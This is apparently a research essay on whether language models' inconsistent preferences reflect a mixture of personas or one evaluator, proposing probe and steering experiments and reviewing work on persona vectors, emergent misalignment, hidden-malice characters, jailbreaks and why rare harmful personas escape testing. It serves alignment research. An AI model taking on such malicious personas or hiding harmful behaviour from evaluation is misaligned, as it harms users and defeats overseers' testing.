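Suppose two models make identical choices when a prompt tells them to be a canoeist or a bird lover. Without a persona prompt, the first model adopts each persona half the time, while the second always answers as an Assistant that slightly prefers kayaks. An experiment that uses only persona prompts could not tell these models apart. Likewise, the results with value prompts in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* cannot show whether an unprompted model is a mixture of personas or a single evaluator.

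A prompted persona may also differ from one that might appear without prompting. When Bai and colleagues described only the chair's personality, the autocratic chair decided sooner and the avoidant chair delayed more. But the autocratic chair still made backup plans, and the avoidant chair rarely passed the decision to the family, though it did so when its rules told it to. The researchers suggest that alignment training may explain why such lapses were rare or absent. If so, the prompts produced something closer to an Assistant playing an autocrat than to an autocratic persona.

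### The recombination test

No published study appears to have compared a model's default choices with a weighted average of its choices under persona prompts, so this evidence is still missing.

A mixture of personas can match a model's overall average without matching its individual choices, so the test has to use individual choices. In Bai and colleagues' study, a chair that was autocratic in 60% of runs and avoidant in the other 40% would operate immediately in 57% of runs, exactly the rate of the chair without a persona. The mixture fits individual cases less well. In the three cases where the autocratic chair's decision varied between runs, it operated immediately in five of nine runs. The mixture therefore predicts about three immediate operations in those cases, but the chair without a persona made none. Three runs per case are too few to settle the matter.

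A researcher could run the test on an open model that answers immediately, and record the probability of each answer label at temperature 1. She would choose 50 outcomes that people disagree about and ask about all 1,225 pairs in both orders. Before looking at the model's default choices, she would write ten personas with three descriptions each, a matching criterion for each description that mentions no character, and three neutral texts of similar length. Together with the default prompt, these make 64 conditions and 156,800 single-letter answers. Gilg and colleagues have already fitted utilities for six personas and the default Assistant on the same 6,000 tasks, so some suitable data may already exist.

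The researcher averages the results from the two orders to get a win rate for each pair in each condition. The mixture model predicts each default win rate as a weighted average of the win rates under the persona prompts. The researcher then finds the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that minimise the squared error over the pairs.

The rival is a single evaluator that has compromised between the same sets of values. It averages the personas' utilities instead of their choices:

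P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ wₖ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y)))).

Here θₖ is persona k's Bradley–Terry score for an outcome. The weights wₖ can't be negative, but they don't have to add up to 1, so the evaluator can be more or less noisy than the personas.

The two models differ most when one persona cares much more than another. Suppose the canoeist's score is 6 higher for the kayak than for the parrot, so he picks the kayak 99.8% of the time. The bird lover's score is 1 higher for the parrot, so she picks the kayak 27% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture picks the kayak in 63% of trials. The compromising evaluator averages the two gaps, which puts the kayak 2.5 ahead, and picks it in 92% of trials.

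To guard against overfitting, the researcher would divide the 50 outcomes into five groups of ten. For each group, she would fit the weights to the 780 pairs among the other 40 outcomes, then predict the 45 pairs within the group. Both models can make these predictions because she has measured the personas' choices between all 50 outcomes. She should also repeat the fit with criterion prompts in place of persona prompts. If the criteria predict the default choices equally well, the result gives no reason to attribute those choices to personas.

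She would then compare cycles. For three outcomes, the probability of a cycle is

P(A over B) P(B over C) P(C over A) + P(B over A) P(C over B) P(A over C).

She would average this over the same triples in every condition. To estimate the uncertainty, she could resample the outcomes 1,000 times and use each sample for all conditions, much as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does when it compares models. The mixture account predicts fewer cycles under the persona prompts than under the matching criteria. It also predicts that the default majority choices will have cycles in the same triples as the weighted average. The compromising evaluator can't produce any majority cycles.

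Two trial runs would check whether the method works. In the first, the researcher creates a known mixture by randomly choosing a persona description for each question from those she left out of the fitting. The method should recover the mixture's weights. In the second, she tells the model to balance the interests of the canoeist and the bird lover, and a single compromising evaluator should fit better than a mixture. A method that can't distinguish these two cases can't be used to diagnose the model's default behavior.

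The set of personas also affects the result. If the default win rate for a pair is higher or lower than every persona's, no weighting of those personas can reproduce it, but adding another persona might make that possible. The researcher should therefore accept an extra persona only if it improves predictions for outcomes she left out of the fitting. She should also repeat the fit with a plain description of the Assistant as one of the personas. If the Assistant gets nearly all the weight, the default is close to a single persona, and any remaining contradictions are within that persona.

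Even a good fit would not be enough, because a varied set of personas can reproduce many patterns of win rates. The last step is to use the fitted weights to predict the results of the branching test, in which the model writes the openings without a persona prompt. For two questions i and j, the predicted covariance is

Σₖ πₖ (pₖ(i) − p(i)) (pₖ(j) − p(j)),

where pₖ(i) is persona k's probability of picking the first option in question i, and p(i) is the weighted average over all the personas. If the observed covariance stays at zero however long the openings are, the weights describe the win rates but not personas that persist.

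## Preference and persona directions inside the network

Several different processes can produce the same win rates, so a model's choices alone can't settle much of the dispute. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also study how it computes a preference, and whether that computation changes when the model writes as a different persona.

### Three possible designs

A network that can adopt many personas could compute their preferences in at least three ways. With a *shared valuation*, it gives each outcome the same value under every persona, and personas differ only in how they act on that value. With *separate valuations*, it represents value along a different direction in activation space for each persona. With *shared machinery*, a single direction represents an outcome's value to the active persona, so the same outcome can get a high value under one persona and a low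 value under another.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the Assistant's utilities, then applies it to the model's activations while an evil persona is active. The three designs predict different results:

| Design | What the Assistant's probe should predict |
|---|---|
| Shared valuation | The Assistant's utilities |
| Separate valuations | Little about the evil persona's utilities |
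| Shared machinery | The evil persona's utilities |

### A preference vector that follows the persona

Gilg and colleagues ran this experiment on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. Their 6,000 tasks came from five public collections, which included real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each model chose between two tasks at a time, and the researchers fitted Thurstone's model to the choices to estimate each task's utility. They then trained a linear probe to predict that utility from the activations at the token that ends the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it.

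On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of the fitting and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

A probe could score well just by recognising kinds of task, such as harmful requests, that the Assistant tends to reject. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents what a text is about. The encoder probe was less accurate for both models, especially on unfamiliar topics.

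A harder test changed the persona and kept the tasks the same. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic. They gave Gemma a conversation in which the reply carried out the task, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. Without a persona prompt, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones. When the prompt described a man called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. With the text encoder, harmful tasks scored lower in both cases, by 3.23 without the persona and 1.01 with it.

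Some of the shift is visible in the text itself, because the encoder's input also includes the persona prompt and its gap shrank by about two thirds. Gemma's gap moved by 5.67, more than twice as far as the encoder's 2.22, which is better evidence than the change of sign. The gap reversed only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, it narrowed but didn't reverse.

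The preference vector also responded to much smaller changes. In one experiment, the prompts were ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, for example by making the person fascinated or bored by talks about AI. The probe ranked the matching task first of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

In the main comparison of personas, the researchers used the evil character and five others: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the Assistant's. The Assistant's probe correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, though this correlation would have been slightly negative if the probe had simply predicted the Assistant's utilities.

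A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. But in all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did.

Even so, the probes were strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among the six personas other than the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and only 0.43 with the active persona's. So a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would typically give scores closer to the mathematician's utilities than to the slacker's. One likely reason is that a probe can learn which topics its training persona likes, and a task's topic doesn't change with the persona.

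Training on several personas makes that shortcut less useful. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation with a held-out persona's utilities rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This increase is probably the study's best evidence that personas share a preference representation, because a rule about one persona's favourite topics would not produce it.

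### What steering adds

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. The share of trials in which Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% to 99% between the strongest push against it and the strongest push towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

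The vector came from the Assistant's choices but also worked for the other personas. Across the six persona prompts, the share rose from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering made even the evil persona choose harmless tasks over harmful ones, so the vector doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

These results are hard to reconcile with fully separate valuations in Gemma. But they don't distinguish a shared valuation from shared machinery, since raising a task's value should make any persona more likely to choose it in either case. The vector might also work by making one task stand out in the prompt, which the researchers don't rule out.

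Steering had a different effect on open-ended questions. It raised a rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9 under the evil persona, but the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale under the Assistant. Machinery shared between the personas would explain this if the vector amplifies whatever the active persona values. But Gemma sometimes refused to play the evil character without steering, so the vector may only have made it refuse less often.

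### Where the evidence is weaker

Steering barely worked on Qwen. It changed how often the model chose a task by at most six percentage points, compared with a swing of 94 points in Gemma at the same strength, even though the probe's predictions were slightly more accurate in Qwen. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and simple steering tends to be less effective on such models.

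Another negative result came from a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned to be a sadist. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe worked well only on its own persona, as we would expect if the two personas had separate valuations.

Eleven characters fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite result. The original model's probe predicted every character's utilities better than the original model's own utilities did. For a character trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the probe's predictions correlated with the character's utilities at 0.25, while the original model's utilities correlated with them at −0.14. Both negative results come from the largest model in the study, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress personas into a shared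 representation while larger ones represent them separately.

Directions other than the preference vector also predict choices. When the researchers removed that vector from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the probe predicted choices on similar tasks almost as well but failed on unfamiliar topics. A second direction predicted the preferences of different personas about as well as the preference vector did, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58.

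Removing the vector from every token left 98% to 99% of Gemma's usual choices unchanged. Other directions may carry the same information, or removing a single direction may be too small a change to affect them.

The researchers also looked for a fixed set of preferences behind all the personas, as the shoggoth view would suggest. If there were one, probes trained on different personas should all have been biased towards it. After the researchers accounted for the training and test personas, the remaining predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities most, but the Assistant, the strategist and Aura were close behind, so no persona stood out. However, the test could only detect preferences like those of the seven personas studied, so a hidden agent with very different preferences could have gone undetected.

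### Which design fits best

Partly shared machinery best explains the results for the prompted personas in Gemma. Fully separate valuations can't explain the transfer between personas or the effect of steering. The Assistant's probe also predicts preferences that oppose the Assistant's, which a purely shared valuation can't explain. An earlier abstract of the study called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper says only that some preference information transfers, which fits the evidence better. The fine-tuned sadist may still have a separate valuation.

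*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotions in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, but the directions for the current speaker overlap with those for characters in stories. Steering along the emotion directions also changes the model's preferences. Different characters therefore seem to share these directions, although the directions represent emotions rather than utilities.

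Both accounts of incoherent preferences are compatible with personas sharing the same machinery. That machinery produces a mixture if the active persona varies from one conversation to the next. If the active persona is always the same Assistant, the model has one evaluator, and its contradictions must have a cause other than switching personas. Researchers have to measure which persona is active to distinguish these cases.

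### Directions for traits and roles

One way to measure a persona is to compare activations with and without a trait, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do in *Persona Vectors*. To find a direction for "evil", for example, they collect answers from a model prompted to be evil and from the same model prompted not to be, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

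They also found directions for sycophancy and for making up facts. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to the activations causes the matching behaviour, and prompts, in-context examples and further training can all shift a model along the same directions. The "evil" vector breaks down into narrower concepts, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which also appear in ordinary text.

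Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to locate the Assistant among other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a bard, a consultant and a hive. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five prompts. The researchers discarded answers that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the rest.

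The roles varied mainly from theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was near the professional end. The Assistant axis is the average activation for the default Assistant's answers minus the average for the roles.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to lose their usual identity. When a prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally identified itself as Qwen. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

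Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions on the axis in conversations where another language model played the user and there was no persona prompt. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. This is direct evidence that a persona reading can change without anyone assigning a persona.

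However, the models' positions on the axis depended mainly on the latest message. Its content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In a forced choice, the latest message is the question, which is worded almost identically every time. The model may therefore return to much the same position whatever came before, and there would then be little variation in persona to explain its contradictions.

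To keep a model near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise a position of 1 to 3, and leaves a position of 5 unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their data and applied this minimum at several layers. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering performance on tests of ability.

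They didn't test whether capping makes preferences more consistent. The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which persona it has moved towards. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. Two personas with opposite preferences could therefore have the same position on the axis.

The language of a conversation also affects the reading. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a separate Assistant axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, where 1 means that two directions match exactly. Two independent estimates of the English axis had a similarity of 0.97.

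The default Assistant fell below the English minimum in all 30 other languages, so a cap set in English would alter even its ordinary behaviour in those languages. Its preferences need not differ as much. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, but no one has measured both the axis and the utilities in the same model.

### Persona features after harmful training

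In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched for personas without specifying them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, here from a set of 2.1 million.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, which made it give malicious answers about other subjects too. They then looked for features that had become more active and steered with the 1,000 most promising ones. The feature with the strongest effect was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models give fewer.

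The feature became more active when 5% of the training examples were bad. The researchers' tests didn't detect malicious answers until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers chose for their apparent meaning had it. A plausible label is therefore not enough to show that a feature controls behaviour.

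Both studies compare different versions of a model, so they measure changes in values, not incoherence. But the fine-tuned models are also inconsistent. Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions, and even the most misaligned model gave acceptable or incoherent answers about two thirds of the time. If a harmful persona produced the misaligned answers, its feature should become more active early in those answers than in other answers to the same question. The researchers averaged the feature's activity over many prompts, which would hide this difference.

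### Directions that change meaning

A persona reading is useful only if the direction means the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that a direction's meaning can change. They used yes-or-no questions to train a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe scored false answers as true and true answers as false.

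The probe might have learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify true answers in both settings. They tested the new probe on a conversation in which the model appeared to claim spiritual powers. Its scores stayed about the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject.

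The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The scores changed much less after the model had written a science fiction story, which suggests that the model's role mattered more than the subject.

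Gilg and colleagues' preference vector may track what the current persona favours rather than a fixed set of good outcomes. Persona directions could also change meaning, since Lampinen and colleagues found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A researcher who finds a "bird lover" direction in short prompts should therefore check that it still identifies bird lovers after a long passage of text.

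### A test of unprompted contradictions

None of these experiments connects persona readings with the model's inconsistent preferences. Most change the persona deliberately, through prompts or fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues let it drift, but they didn't ask the model to choose between outcomes. A further experiment should test whether, when a model's choices are inconsistent, the persona reading just before each choice predicts which option it picks, and whether holding that reading fixed removes the inconsistency.

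The test works only if the reading varies, but the reading is the same every time a model answers the same prompt immediately. The branching design described earlier solves this because each unprompted opening leaves the activations in a different state.

The researcher first needs a way to identify personas from ordinary text. She could have the model write openings under several persona prompts, remove the prompts, and train a classifier to predict the persona from the activations at the end of each opening. The classifier then gives a probability πᵢₖ that unprompted opening i belongs to persona k. The Assistant should be one of the personas.

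She should take this reading before the question appears, because a language model processes text from left to right, so activations at the end of the opening can't contain information about the options or the choice. A later reading might contain that information. When Gilg and colleagues copied the activations from the end of one question into a version with the tasks in the opposite order, they reversed Gemma's choice more than half the time, so the activations at the end of the question seem to contain the choice.

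The persona-mixture account then predicts a win rate for each opening:

Pᵢ(x over y) = Σₖ πᵢₖ Pₖ(x over y),

where Pₖ comes from the persona prompts. Suppose again that the canoeist picks the kayak over the parrot in 90% of trials and the bird lover does so in 20%. If the reading gives the canoeist a probability of 0.9, the kayak should win 83% of the time. If it gives him 0.3, the kayak should win 41% of the time, and the majority choice reverses.

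The researcher can compare these predictions with the choices the model makes after openings she left out of the fitting. If she plots observed win rates against predicted ones for each pair of outcomes, the slope should be near 1 if the preferences come from a mixture and the readings are accurate, and near 0 if the inconsistency has nothing to do with personas. She should also train a classifier on a text encoder, as Gilg and colleagues did, and ask about subjects unrelated to the openings, as in the branching test.

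In the second part, she holds the persona fixed. Let the vⱼ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that separate the personas, and mⱼ the typical position of the chosen persona on each one. She changes the activations to

h ← h + Σⱼ (mⱼ − ⟨h, vⱼ⟩) vⱼ.

Unlike activation capping, this intervention moves the reading to its target whether it starts above or below. It has to apply throughout the context, because the network keeps using what it computed for earlier tokens. Changing only the last token would leave the earlier persona information in place. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that when Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it has 64,000 separate channels of information from the previous 100.

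The reading should be fixed on one persona at a time, because holding it at its average could produce a blend of the canoeist and the bird lover that is just as inconsistent as before. With the reading fixed on the canoeist, the model should choose the kayak about 90% of the time after every opening, and with it fixed on the bird lover, about 20%. Answers to different questions after the same opening should no longer be correlated. If the model's default majority choices form a cycle, the cycle should disappear under each persona.

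If the intervention doesn't remove the inconsistency, the result will be hard to interpret unless the researcher has checked that the method works. She could tell the model that it is a bird lover while holding its activation along the persona directions at the canoeist's value. If it still chooses like a bird lover, other directions must be carrying the persona, much as Gemma kept its preferences after its preference vector was removed. She should also test changes of the same size along random directions and confirm that the model still prefers $500,000 to $10. An intervention that damages the model's ability to compare outcomes could change its contradictions for reasons unrelated to personas.

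Both parts of the test have to succeed. If a reading predicts choices but has no effect on them, it may only reflect the subject of the opening. If an intervention makes choices consistent but the natural reading doesn't predict them, the intervention may work like a hidden persona prompt, which can't show that the persona caused the original contradictions.

Cycles within a single context need another test because the options themselves could change the persona. For instance, mentioning an athlete might favour a sports-loving persona. If the model reads the same opening before all three questions, its persona reading is identical until the options appear, so the researcher can hold the reading at that value while the model processes the options. If the cycle disappears, the options were changing the persona. If it remains, and the intervention has passed the other checks, the contradiction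 probably arises within one evaluator or from a blend of personas that was present before the question.

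## What each account implies for alignment training

Suppose developers ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, and it makes a harmful choice 0.9% of the time. A single evaluator that errs on 0.9% of questions would produce this figure. So would a mixture in which one persona has a weight of 1% and chooses harmfully 90% of the time, while the other personas never do.

The two accounts differ when the model makes many choices in one conversation. Over 20 choices, an evaluator with independent errors has a 1 − 0.991²⁰ = 16.5% chance of making at least one harmful choice, and almost no chance of making ten or more. If the harmful persona instead persists throughout a conversation, only about 1% of conversations contain a harmful choice, but nearly all of those contain ten or more. The average is 0.18 harmful choices per conversation in both cases.

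The rare persona is also easier to miss in testing. If developers ran 17 conversations of 20 choices each, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful choice from the noisy evaluator, but only a 16% chance of seeing one from the persona. To improve their chance of finding the persona, they would need to run more separate conversations, since asking more questions in each one would hardly help.

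### Correcting a single evaluator

On the single-evaluator account, training can target both the utilities and the noise. Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the utilities of Llama 3.1 8B to match those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected to represent the public. They simulated the assembly with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which answered each question as six different citizens. They took each citizen's age, occupation, income and other details from US census data, and assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans at random.

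If a share p of the six citizens chose option A, the training minimised

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B),

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities for the two answers. This is lowest when P(A) equals p, so a vote of four to two trains the model to answer "A" two thirds of the time. A second term kept the model's activations on ordinary instructions close to their original values.

After training on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2%. In open questions, it named the option with its highest fitted utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. Training therefore changed the model's average choices a lot, while its free answers matched its utilities only somewhat less often. Neither figure shows whether the model contradicted itself less often after training.

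The method may have taught the model to be inconsistent, because its target is a mixture of simulated people. A single evaluator can match a four-to-two vote only by treating the options as close in value or by judging them noisily. Six votes also give only a rough estimate of public opinion. If the population were evenly divided, six random citizens would still favor one side 69% of the time, so many of the training targets would lean one way by chance.

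Developers could reduce noise by having a model reason before it answers, which made GPT-5.4's choices more consistent in the ladder experiment. They could also train it to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to do this. Both start with a clean prompt and a wrapped version of it, which adds either a user's mistaken opinion or a jailbreak (text designed to get a harmful request past the model's refusals).

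In the first method, the model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. The second method works on activations. It minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

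The two methods were about equally good at stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation training let many more through. But training on answers also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The model answered 75.5% of these, compared with 88.3% after activation training.

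These results don't show that noise was the original problem, because the persona-mixture account can also explain them. One of the jailbreaks told the model to play a cocky internet user who never declines a question. On this account, that instruction gives more weight to a reckless persona, and the training taught the model to keep answering as the Assistant. The two methods may do this differently. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, training on answers made the answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike but the activations less alike. A model could therefore pass a test of its answers while its persona reading still changed with the prompt.

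Developers could use the same training to make preferences more stable across wordings, which might remove some of the reversals in the ladder experiment. The training wouldn't remove a cycle that a model produces under every wording, because the clean answers would contain the same cycle.

### Choosing a persona and holding it in place

If a model's answers come from a mixture of personas, developers need to control which persona answers, how stable it is, and how the rare personas behave. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) describe a method for controlling the first two. They trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to take on each of 11 personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

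The researchers first wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and the researchers trained it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on both.

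To measure the effect, they gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such choices, they scored about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. Training on the loving constitution strengthened the models' preferences for some traits and against others, which spread the scores out. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

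We would expect a wider spread of scores if one persona had gained weight at the expense of others, but also if a single evaluator had larger utility gaps or less noise, so this result doesn't favour either account.

The persistence tests are more relevant to the mixture account. In one, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued when the user said "Tell me more." The first reply was evidence that an ordinary assistant was speaking, so it should have pulled the trained model out of character. A classifier predicted the persona from the second reply. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the reflections and self-conversations, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

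A score of 0.95 does not rule out a harmful persona that writes 1% of conversations. The method also worked for the malicious character, so whether a firmly held persona is good depends on its constitution.

When developers reward or penalise the model's own samples, rare personas are harder to train because they produce few of those samples. A persona with a weight of 1% produces about one in a hundred. Suppose this persona chooses harmfully 90% of the time and the others never do. If training cuts its weight from 1% to 0.1% without changing its values, the average rate of harmful choices falls from 0.9% to 0.09%. But if a user's message is 1,000 times as likely in that persona's conversations as in the others, Bayes' rule raises its weight to about 50%, and the model chooses harmfully about 45% of the time.

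### Emergent misalignment as a change in weights

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case in which training may change persona weights by accident. A model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other ways. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a programmer who secretly adds security flaws to a user's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable.

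Suppose a malicious persona has a weight of 1% and writes insecure code in half of its replies, while a careful persona has the remaining 99% and writes insecure code in 5% of its replies. If training followed Bayes' rule exactly, one insecure example would raise the malicious persona's weight to 9%, two to 50%, and three to 91%. Real training changes the parameters gradually, but it should also increase the malicious persona's weight.

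This explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the prompts to ask for it. Both personas might then write insecure code 90% of the time, since even a careful programmer may do so when asked. The examples would no longer distinguish the personas, so the malicious one would stay at 1%.

Inoculation reduces emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts, but *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) found that the bad behaviour was easy to bring back. Inoculated models misbehaved when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told only that they write insecure code. Even a prompt about writing secure code caused some misbehaviour.

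Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same weakness in two other remedies: mixing good data with the bad during training, and training on good data afterwards. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless dialogue. Without a special prompt, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure code data, the rate was 22.3%.

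In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn "conditional personas". In the mixture formula, the malicious persona's weight would be near zero for most prompts and much higher for prompts that resemble the bad data.

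If training mainly changes the weights on different personas, its effects should also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of harmless training data, even on unrelated subjects, could undo emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a model almost immediately and permanently, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

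### Explanations without personas

Emergent misalignment could arise without personas if a single evaluator learned to value harm more and applied that lesson beyond the subject it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) explain why the lesson might spread. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give harmful answers in general, or only to medical questions. Both fit the training data, but they found the general solution more stable and more efficient. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they report producing the narrow kind by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects.

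The persona explanation can be combined with the one in the title, though the title's wording suggests they are rivals. The general solution might be efficient because the base model has already learned to write malicious characters, so training only has to make one of them more likely.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations on each of 822 test prompts were from its average activations on the training prompts. After the training, another model scored how harmful the answers were. Answers tended to be less harmful the further their prompts were from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations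 from before the harmful training could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

Li, Dai and colleagues then compared harmful training with prompting the original model to be evil. In four models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 after harmful training but −0.08 with the evil prompt, where it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona.

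This is good evidence against one version of the persona explanation, in which training gives an evil persona the same high weight on every prompt. It is much weaker evidence against versions in which the weight depends on the prompt. If the evil persona's weight were highest on prompts like the training data, harm would fall with distance from that data, as observed. An evil system prompt would set the persona for every question, so harm should not depend on distance in that case.

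Another of their results is harder to explain with personas. Changing the format of the training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code with the same content, lowered the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The same bad advice should be similar evidence of malice in either format, although a reader might attribute an error in code to carelessness.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could have very different profiles across these behaviours. This is hard to explain with a single shared bad persona, but several bad personas or lessons specific to each dataset could explain it. Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of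 emergent misalignment as contested, and point out that researchers have tested each explanation with different models and data.

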